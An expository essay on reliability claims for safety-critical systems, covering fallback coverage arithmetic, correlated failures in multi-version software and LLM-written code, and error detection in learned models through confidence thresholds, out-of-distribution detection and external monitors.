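# Reliability claims that assume a system can recognize its own failures

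## What it means to multiply reliability by fallback coverage

For dangerous tasks, engineers usually pair a base system, which does the work in normal operation, with a fallback that takes over when the base system fails. A driving program may have a second computer that can stop the car, or a driver who can grab the wheel. A model that reads medical scans may have a radiologist as its fallback. An LLM agent, a large language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may have a human reviewer or a program that checks its work. If the base system fails in 1 case out of 100, and the fallback corrects 99 out of every 100 failures, then by simple multiplication only 1 case in 10,000 should end badly.

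People calculate such figures because they usually cannot measure them. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, expected airliner flight-control computers to need a failure probability of at most one in a billion over ten hours of flight, and judged that demonstrating this by life testing would be impractical. Multiplying two modest figures, each from a modest trial, may avoid this problem, depending on what the second trial measured.

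### The formula and its three steps

The calculation has this form:

system failure rate = p × (1 − c)

Here p is the base failure rate, the share of cases (or the rate per hour) in which the base system alone would fail. The fallback coverage, c, is the share of those failures that the whole arrangement catches and corrects. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, writes the same expression as (1 − c) × f, where f is the frequency of disturbances, and limits it to a simple scenario in which disturbances are rare.

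The quantity c is the conditional probability of a rescue given that the base system has failed, so it doesn't count routine cases the fallback would have handled well. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, study the simplest arrangement of this kind, a main program and a checker that inspects each output and raises an alarm if it looks wrong. They point out that the checker's coverage can't be defined without assuming a particular main program or a distribution of possible ones, because the same checker faces different errors behind a different program. In principle, a change in the faults or in the mix of cases can move its coverage to any value between 0 and 1.

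A rescue takes three steps, and c is their product:

c = d × h × s

- d, the detection rate, is the share of the base system's failures that someone or something notices in time to act.
- h is the share of noticed failures in which control actually reaches the fallback before the harm is done.
- s is the share of handed-over failures that the fallback puts right.

Each factor is a fraction of what remains after the previous step, so the equation holds exactly even if the steps are not independent. Errors come from the numbers people put into it.

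Bavuso divided coverage in much the same way for aircraft computers, into detecting a fault, isolating it to a replaceable unit, and recovering. Analysts usually count the whole system as failed if any of these steps fails. Bavuso's memorandum modelled a flight-control computer with ten processors and five data buses, once with eight memory modules and once with ten. The version with ten modules had more spare memory but a higher probability of failure. Bavuso attributed this to the extra modules raising the chance of a second fault while the machine was still recovering from the first. The model treated every such coincidence as fatal, so a spare helped only if the machine finished switching to it before the next fault. This assumption was deliberately pessimistic, since the real machine could have survived many of these coincidences.

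### A worked example

In the opening example, the base system fails in 1% of cases, or 10,000 in a million. The fallback corrects 99% of the failures it receives. If it receives all 10,000, it leaves 100 uncorrected, which gives the claimed overall failure rate of 0.01%.

Now suppose that only 60% of the failures raise an alarm, and that every alarm leads to a prompt handover, so h is 1. The fallback receives 6,000 failures and corrects 5,940, leaving 60. The other 4,000 raise no alarm, so they never reach the fallback. The total is 4,060 uncorrected failures in a million, or 0.4% + 0.006% = 0.406%, about forty times the claimed rate. In the notation above, c is 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, not 0.99.

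The sum splits the failures into two groups, and the split holds in general:

p × (1 − c) = p × (1 − d) + p × d × (1 − h × s)

The term p(1 − d) is the rate of undetected failures. It does not depend on h or s, so it is a floor that no improvement to the fallback can lower. The table varies the example to show this.

| Share of failures noticed | Share of received failures the fallback corrects | Failures per million cases |
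|---|---|---|
| 100% (the claim) | 99% | 100 |
| 60% | 90% | 4,600 |
| 60% | 99% | 4,060 |
| 60% | 100% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 1,090 |
| 99% | 99% | 199 |

When the system notices 60% of its failures, replacing a mediocre fallback with a flawless one removes 600 failures out of 4,600. Keeping the fallback at 99% and raising detection from 60% to 90% removes nearly 3,000. If d is the fraction of failures detected, a fallback can reduce the base failure rate by a factor of at most 1/(1 − d). At 60% detection that factor is 2.5, far below the factor of 100 the claim requires.

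Improving the base system lowers the floor only if it removes failures that would have gone unnoticed, and it may not. Suppose engineers halve the base failure rate in the example, from 10,000 to 5,000 per million, but every failure they remove is one that would have raised an alarm. The 4,000 silent failures remain, so the detection rate drops to 20%, and the system fails 4,010 times per million instead of 4,060. Popov and Strigini describe a worse possibility, in which a programmer fixes a bug that the checker used to catch and introduces another that it misses. The base program could then fail less often while the complete system fails more often.

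### The two substitutions

Getting from 0.406% to 0.01% requires setting d to 1, an assumption that reliability claims usually leave unstated. Often the assumption comes from how the fallback was tested, without anyone choosing it. For example, researchers might collect 1,000 scans that a diagnostic model has misread, give them to radiologists, and count how many the radiologists read correctly. This trial measures s. It doesn't measure how often the model's errors would reach a radiologist in a working hospital, because the researchers picked out the misread scans themselves.

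A different substitution affects s. The formula needs the fallback's success rate on the base system's failures, but a developer usually has its average success rate over all cases. Suppose a radiologist and the model are each 99% accurate across a million ordinary scans, so each misreads 10,000. If they misread entirely different scans, the radiologist can correct every one of the model's errors, and if they misread the same scans, the radiologist corrects none. The two averages are consistent with any amount of overlap. If the radiologist's success rate on the model's errors is 80%, the system fails in 0.2% of cases even with perfect detection, twenty times the claimed rate. With 60% detection, it fails in 0.52%. How much the errors of real pairs of systems overlap depends on failure correlation, the tendency of two parts to fail together more often than they would if their failures were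 independent.

Averages are misleading for detection too, and Popov and Strigini calculate the size of the error. Suppose that 90% of cases are routine and 10% are hard. On routine cases the base system fails 0.1% of the time and the detector notices 99% of those failures. On hard cases the base system fails 9.1% of the time and the detector notices half of those failures. The overall base failure rate is again 1%. An assessor might measure the detection rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of cases, which gives 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%. Multiplying the base failure rate by the share of failures missed then gives an undetected failure rate of 1% × 5.9%, or 0.059%. But in a million cases there are 9,100 failures on hard cases, of which the detector misses 4,550, and 900 on routine cases, of which it misses 9. The actual undetected failure rate is therefore 0.456%, nearly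 eight times the estimate.

The assessor weighted the groups by how often they occur, when the formula needs them weighted by how often the base system fails in them. Popov and Strigini express the gap as a covariance:

undetected failure rate = p × (1 − average detection rate) − covariance

The covariance is between the base system's chance of failing on a case and the detector's chance of noticing if it does, measured across cases. In the example, detection is worst where failures are most common, so the covariance is negative, and subtracting it makes the result larger. The covariance could also be positive, for instance if hard cases produced obvious errors. Since an assessor does not normally know the sign, they cannot safely treat the simple product as either an upper or a lower limit.

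### What does the noticing

In Popov and Strigini's scheme, each case handled by a system with a detector has one of four outcomes: the base system is right and no alarm sounds, it is right but an alarm sounds (a false alarm), it fails and an alarm sounds, or it fails and no alarm sounds. The detection rate covers only the cases where the base system fails, so it is easy to inflate. A detector that raises an alarm on every case has a detection rate of 100%, but it also sends every case to the fallback. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

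Three different things can serve as the detector. The easiest to obtain is the base system's own report: a classifier attaches a low confidence score to its answer, or an agent states that it could not finish the task. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, counts these among the measures that can catch a learned model's errors during operation. For a confidence score to be useful, Burton writes, about 80% of the objects that a model detects with a score of 0.8 should really be there. But the same model produces both the report and the mistake, so whatever caused the mistake may also have made the report wrong.

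A separate monitor, which watches the base system and determines whether to call the fallback, avoids some of that. Popov and Strigini illustrate its limits with a program that computes sines. A sine can never exceed 1, so a monitor can flag any larger output without having the right answer. But it cannot detect the error if the program outputs 0.3 when the right answer is 0.8. A complete check exists for a few tasks. If the calculation is reversible, the monitor can run it backwards and compare the result with the original input. For other tasks, the errors a monitor can catch depend on the rules someone thought to give it.

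Burton applies this to software that looks for pedestrians in camera images. Checking whether detected pedestrians change plausibly over time can expose a phantom, a pedestrian who is not there. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because the output contains nothing to check, so finding the error takes another source of information, such as radar. Burton acknowledges that some classes of error may have no effective detector during operation. This is a reason to report a detection rate for each class of error separately, as Burton asks. If missed pedestrians make up 40% of a system's failures, a monitor that catches none of them but catches every other failure has an overall detection rate of 60%, despite its perfect record on the errors it looks for.

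The remaining detector is a person watching the system. Strigini treats manual controls on an automated assembly line as fault tolerance, since an operator who takes over from a failed computer does what a standby computer would do. But the operator has to notice the failure as well as correct it, and skill at correcting does not help if the failure goes unnoticed. A radiologist who sees only the scans that a model has referred is purely the fallback, because the model is the detector. People also change in ways that a checking program does not. Strigini remarks that a period without accidents might reduce alertness in an organisation. If the same holds for a person watching a machine, a lower p may also lower d, which would cancel some of the gain from a more reliable base system.

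### Where "coverage" comes from, and what else it means

The term grew out of work on computers that repair themselves. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, credit the concept to Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, who presented a paper on reliability models for self-repairing computers at a 1969 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. They call the concept's introduction the major event in reliability modelling. Bavuso cites earlier work, by Roth and colleagues in 1967. The two dates are close, and Bouricius, Carter and colleagues (1971) describe *Reliability Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computers* as a summary of four years of their own modelling. As in the worked example, no number of spare parts helps a self-repairing computer with a fault that it never finds.

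Even within this tradition, "coverage" has more than one meaning. Bavuso's coverage includes the whole chain from detection to recovery, which corresponds to c. Popov and Strigini's checker coverage and Burton's diagnostic coverage include only detection, which corresponds to d. Anyone who uses a paper's detection figure for c is assuming that the fallback always succeeds.

"Coverage" also has two meanings unrelated to recovering from failures. In machine learning, it often means the acceptance rate, the share of all cases that the base system handles itself instead of passing on. A diagnostic model with an acceptance rate of 95% refers 50,000 scans in a million to a clinician. If it would misread 10,000 in a million on its own, the referred scans could include all of those or none. The acceptance rate does not determine which, and raising it sends the clinician fewer cases. In software testing,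 the word means test coverage, which course slides from Colorado State University define as the number of program elements that a set of tests exercises, divided by the total number. The slides add that complete coverage does not guarantee finding all the faults. A sentence such as "the system has 99% coverage" could therefore mean that the system recovers from nearly all its failures, that it handles nearly all cases itself, or that its tests ran nearly every line of its code.

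### The product inside a safety case

Reliability figures of this kind usually form part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment of a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to other industries, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Driverless cars now need one under international rules. The regulation that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026 takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, manufacturers would have to submit claims, arguments and supporting evidence,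 according to the same publisher's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI safety cases because it rests a claim, that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. A multiplied failure rate can hide the same gap. The trials of the base system and the fallback are evidence, and the figure of 0.01% is a claim. The multiplication is the argument that connects them, and it assumes that the base system's failures get noticed, that control passes in time, and that the fallback does as well on those failures as it did in its trial. Each assumption could be false, and each needs evidence that the two trials may not have been designed to collect.

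## Why two channels tend to fail on the same cases

Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two channels assumes that the channels fail independently. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For channels A and B, this means that B fails just as often on the cases that defeat A as it does on cases in general:

P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

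The joint failure rate of two channels equals the product of their separate rates only if the channels fail independently. If they do, two channels that each fail once in a thousand cases fail together once in a million.

The assumption that two channels fail independently comes from hardware. Physical parts wear out, and two copies of a part usually do so at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, cautions that this reasoning does not carry over directly to software, where failures come from design mistakes. A program with such a mistake fails whenever the triggering circumstances arise, and an exact copy given the same input fails too. Engineers who want a second software channel may therefore commission a different program from a different team, a practice known as N-version programming.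 Even if the teams never talk to each other, their programs do not necessarily fail independently.

### How difficulty links the failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfect separation between teams does not guarantee that their programs fail independently. Of all the programs that teams might write for a task, some share would fail on a given case x. That share, the difficulty function θ(x), is also the chance that a channel built by one such team fails on x.

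If we draw two programs at random from this population and give both the same case, they fail independently on that case because the teams worked separately. The chance that both fail is therefore θ(x)².

In operation the case varies too. The base failure rate p is the average of θ(x) over all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up. This average is written E[θ]. The joint failure rate is the average of the squares, E[θ²]. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs from case to case, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives:

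joint failure rate = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the familiar product. The second is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So, averaged over all the pairs of programs that teams might write, joint failures are at least as common as the product predicts, and more common whenever difficulty varies.

Two channels tend to fail on the same cases even though neither influences the other. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because tails on one coin is weak evidence for the second condition. Similarly, a failure by channel A is evidence that the case is hard, and channel B fails more often than usual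 on hard cases.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 90% of cases have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.1. Then:

- average failure rate = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.09%
- joint failure rate according to the product = 0.0109² = 0.012%
- actual joint failure rate = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.100%

Both channels fail on the same case more than eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Hard cases are a tenth of all cases but account for 92% of each channel's failures, so when channel A fails, the case is probably hard. Channel B's failure rate then rises from 1.09% to 9.2%. If A is the base system and B is the fallback, B corrects 90.8% of the failures it receives, compared with its 98.9% success rate over all cases.

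The next table keeps the average failure rate at 1.09% and changes only how the difficulty is spread.

| Difficulty of the cases | Joint failures per million cases | B's failure rate when A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| All cases 0.0109 | 119 | 1.09% |
| 90% at 0.001, 10% at 0.1 | 1,001 | 9.2% |
| 99% at 0.001, 1% at 0.991 | 9,822 | 90.1% |

Measuring each channel's failure rate separately would give the same result in all three rows. In the last row, nearly every channel gets the same 1% of cases wrong, so adding a second channel removes only about a tenth of the failures.

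The same problem limits the benefit of adding more channels. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails in 2 cases out of 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut that rate by a factor of more than 100,000. When difficulty varies between cases, the vote cuts the rate by a factor of about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five. If some cases have a difficulty above 0.5, most programs get them wrong, and adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer more likely on those cases.

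### Channels built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result describes two channels built in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to channels built by different methods, for instance with different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The chance that both channels fail on case x is θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging this over all cases gives:

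joint failure rate = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the channels fail together less often than the product predicts.

The joint failure rate depends on how many hard cases the two methods share. In the earlier example, each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on a tenth of the cases and 0.001 on the rest. If both methods find the same tenth hard, the joint failure rate is 0.100%, as before. If they share half of their hard cases, it is 0.051%. If they share none, it is 0.002%, less than a fifth of the product of the two methods' failure rates. That product is exactly right when 1% of all cases are hard for both methods, the overlap expected by chance if the two tenths are unrelated.

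Two well-chosen methods could in principle fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system. The one negative correlation they mention comes from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. If it is much less reliable than the first, the mixed pair can fail more often than two channels that both use the better method.

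Both formulas give averages over all the channels a method might produce. A particular pair could share all of its failures or none. The same equation holds for that pair if θA and θB are replaced by the two channels' actual results on each case, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. But someone then has to measure the covariance, which may be impossible for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates life-critical systems require.

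### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same requirements for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

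Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some coincidences would occur even if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. They used the programs' failure rates to find the chance that no program fails on a given input and the chance that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the figures, gives an expected total of about 127 coincidences over a million inputs. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

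The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million. Multiplying their individual failure rates predicts 0.36 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 36.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also qualifies. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

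The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, an originator of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the problem was too small, the testing too light and the development process too casual. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also cited their own six-program experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

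In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. The group had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so their best evidence is the NASA experiment. It had 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the UCLA group's. Eckhardt's team, which included Kelly, one of the critics, again rejected independence. Nobody had run a controlled comparison, so a stricter process might still reduce the correlation. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested.

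### What a second channel is still worth

A second channel can still help when failures are not independent. In the 1986 experiment, a randomly chosen second program would have given the right answer on about 98% of the inputs where the first one failed. Majority voting in groups of three lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. Multiplying the programs' failure rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted a factor of more than 600. The benefit also varied a lot, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

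In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with LLM agents as the programmers. They used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. It occurred in all three languages and with several of the agents.

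Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting seems to have removed the scattered failures and left one block of inputs that many of the programs got wrong.

Voting among programs helps less when they all come from the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or older, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement in reliability that would be expected if their failures were independent, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Prompting a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so using a different model is a better way to get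 different failures.

### A monitor is also a second channel

A monitor can fail on the same cases as the base system, even though it judges answers instead of producing them. Under Popov and Strigini's formula, if the monitor tends to miss errors on the cases where the base system tends to make them, the rate of undetected failures is higher than the product of their average failure probabilities. The difference is the covariance between the base system's chance of making an error on a case and the monitor's chance of missing it.

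A monitor that works out its own yes-or-no answer and raises an alarm if the base system's answer is different misses an error only when it makes the same one, so every missed error is a joint failure. Suppose the monitor and the base system are built in the same way, with a difficulty of 0.001 on 90% of cases and 0.1 on the rest. The monitor is wrong in only 1.09% of cases, but it misses 9.2% of the base system's errors, so the detection rate d is 90.8%.

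Comparing answers works better when there are many ways to be wrong, because two channels can then both fail and still disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. Backup procedures then let the aircraft continue and land safely. In the dispute over the 1986 experiment, Joseph argued that joint failures should count against a voting system only if the wrong outputs are similar. That is reasonable for a system that can stop safely when its channels disagree, but much less so for one that has to keep working, because without a majority it has no usable answer.

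Shared input can make this covariance positive, as when the base system and the monitor both rely on a camera image in which fog hides a pedestrian. Shared processing of the input can have the same effect. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in the readings of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. That software had no separately designed backup, although other parts of Airbus flight-control systems do.

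Small differences in input or internal state can sometimes keep two channels from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues report that pairs of Tandem computers, running the same software slightly out of step, survived 82% of the failures it caused. But when researchers reran the programs from the 1986 experiment on slightly changed versions of failed inputs, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The wider the range of inputs a fault affects, the more likely the second attempt is to fail too.

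Training data can link a learned base system to its monitor in the same way. If the data contain few examples of an unusual situation, both may handle it badly. This concern also applies to neural networks that read different sensors and to language models that check one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary ones. Tests on ordinary cases could therefore make a monitor look more independent of the base system than it is.

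A monitor's designers can also share the misconceptions of the people who built the base system. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that mistakes that are easy for programmers to make are also easy for test writers to make. A monitor's rules could miss faults for the same reason.

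Designers can remove some of these links. Nuclear protection systems often have channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, so that one faulty sensor does not mislead both. Designers can also make the monitor so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults, which calls for a different calculation. Littlewood and colleagues warn that separate sensors help mainly with physical faults. The teams that program the two channels can still make the same design mistake, so even a system with separate sensors needs evidence that the channels' failures are not strongly correlated.

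## How a learned system can detect its own errors, and which errors escape

When a neural network misreads a road sign, the car has no correct answer to check against. A detector has to rely on indirect evidence: how strongly the network favours one answer, whether other networks agree, how closely the image resembles the training data, or whether the output breaks a known rule. Most detectors score how suspicious a case looks. If the score exceeds a threshold, they trigger an action, such as passing the case to a person, slowing down or stopping. If an error scores below the threshold, the system treats it as a correct answer.

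### Thresholds on confidence

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label it knows and answers with the most probable one. The simplest error detector uses that probability as a confidence score and accepts the answer only if the score is high enough, an approach called selective prediction. Medical AI can use it to refer uncertain scans to clinicians, and an LLM agent's stated confidence could also serve as a confidence score.

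Let s be the suspicion score of a case (low confidence means high suspicion) and τ the threshold. Then:

acceptance rate = (cases with s ≤ τ) / (all cases)

error rate among accepted cases = (wrong answers with s ≤ τ) / (cases with s ≤ τ)

A stricter threshold accepts fewer cases, and if the score is any good, a smaller share of them are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots this error rate (risk) against the share of cases accepted (coverage) for every possible threshold.

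*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The network got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The suspicion score was entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several labels. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Share of images accepted | Errors among them | Error rate among accepted images | Share of all errors detected | Share of alarms that are real |
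|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 0% | no alarms |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 86% | 31% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 94% | 22% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 99% | 14% |

Rejecting the 10% of images on which the network was least confident removes 60% of the errors. After that, catching each further error requires rejecting more images. Lowering acceptance from 70% to 50% rejects another 2,000 images but catches only 35 more errors. Eight errors remain in the accepted half. These figures come from one training run on one dataset, so another network would give different ones.

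To promise an error rate in advance, a developer can choose the threshold with a separate set of labelled images. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the errors among the accepted images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance in the sample. The developer then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit below the target. Gogulapati did this with a target of 5% and 1,000 labelled images. The chosen threshold accepted 846 of them, with 15 errors, which gave an upper limit of 4.0%. On the 10,000 test images, it accepted 85%, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, the limits were looser, and the chosen threshold accepted 71% of the test images.

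This guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also limits the error rate among accepted answers, not the share of errors missed. Gogulapati's threshold comfortably met its target but let through 174 of the 708 errors, so its detection rate d was only 75%.

### Better scores and ensembles

The shape of the curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real curves with an ideal one, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. If a is the model's overall accuracy and the acceptance rate is r, then the ideal accuracy among accepted cases is:

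- 100% if r is at most a
- a/r if r is greater than a

Gogulapati's network had an accuracy of 92.9%, so with an ideal ranking it could have accepted 90% of the images without error, but it made 281 errors on the images it accepted.

Burton's test for a confidence score does not measure this gap. The test requires that about 80% of the objects detected with a score of 0.8 are really there. A model that is right in 99% of cases and always reports a confidence of 0.99 passes perfectly, but its scores don't help identify the 1% it gets wrong. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with images in 100 classes, a standard method of rescaling the scores brought them closer to the true accuracy but left the gap largely unchanged, because rescaling mostly keeps the cases in the same order.

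An ensemble can change how cases rank by confidence. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities for each case. If the networks disagree, the average is spread over several labels, and its confidence can fall below the threshold. Of the methods that Rabanser and Papernot compared, an ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap the most.

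Disagreement among the networks exposes only errors that some of them avoid. Networks built by the same method from the same data have what Eckhardt and Lee call the same difficulty function, so they tend to fail on the same cases. If all five confidently give the same wrong answer, their average is also confidently wrong.

### Why confident errors escape

A network computes its answer and its confidence from the same internal features. If it has learned to recognise trucks by a feature that another object shares, that feature produces both the wrong label and the high confidence. In a sample of 1,000 images, Gogulapati's network had an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%.

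Errors that originate in the training data are even harder to catch. Suppose the people who labelled the data gave one kind of road sign the wrong label throughout. The network learns the wrong label and gives it with high confidence. Four more networks trained on the same data give the same label, and a detector that compares the image with the training set does not flag it, because the training set contains similar images. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the evaluation counts the wrong answer as correct, so the error is left out of the measured detection rate.

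Correct labels do not prevent all such errors. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that rare conditions tend to be underrepresented in training data. A model can also fail on things the data include. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a developer who picks the training settings with the best overall score and gets a model that never learned one particular traffic sign.

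Confidence becomes less useful when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The curves fell further below the ideal as the changes grew stronger. The researchers called the resulting models "over-confidently wrong". A confidence threshold chosen on ordinary cases may therefore miss the most errors under the conditions where the base system makes the most.

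### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong answer

Networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data, so many detectors look for unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. A typical detector measures how far the network's internal features for a new image are from those of the training images, and rejects the image if the distance is too large.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong target for a safety monitor. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs raises false alarms when the system would have answered correctly, and it misses the system's errors on familiar inputs. In one of their examples, a network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs. When they brightened the photographs, accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first level, 55.2% at the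 second and 37.9% at the third, with no particular level marking the point where the images become unfamiliar.

Suppose this network handles 9,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 at the first level of brightening, and makes 567 errors on the ordinary ones and 196 on the brightened ones. A detector of unfamiliar images that separates the two groups perfectly would reject all the brightened photographs, but it would catch only 196 of the 763 errors, or 26%. About four out of five of its alarms would be false, because the network gets 804 of the 1,000 brightened photographs right.

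Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They found that very good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which methods tuned for unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures. In Gogulapati's experiment, a simple distance score left 461 errors among the accepted 90% of images, compared with 281 for entropy. Combining distance with the confidence scores ranked errors less accurately than confidence alone. More elaborate distance measures, which Gogulapati did not test, might do better.

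Detectors of this kind can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's internal representations of the two were similar. A distance-based detector gave a dog a higher suspicion score than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the network's confidence doesn't solve the problem, because confidence measures how strongly the network favors one of its three labels over the others, not whether any of them fits. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and larger models do not remove this mismatch between what the methods measure and whether an input is unfamiliar.

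A real system encounters both familiar cases that it gets wrong and cases unlike anything in its training data. Evaluations still mostly treat the two separately, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026). To measure d for a working system, an assessor needs a test that includes both in realistic proportions.

### Separate monitors

A monitor outside the model can use information that the model's own scores lack. The simplest kind checks operating conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. A monitor can compare the aircraft's position, the weather or the time of day with the designers' limits, and reject the software's output when conditions fall outside them. It will not detect an error made within those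 limits, so Dario and colleagues propose combining it with monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for errors of the model itself.

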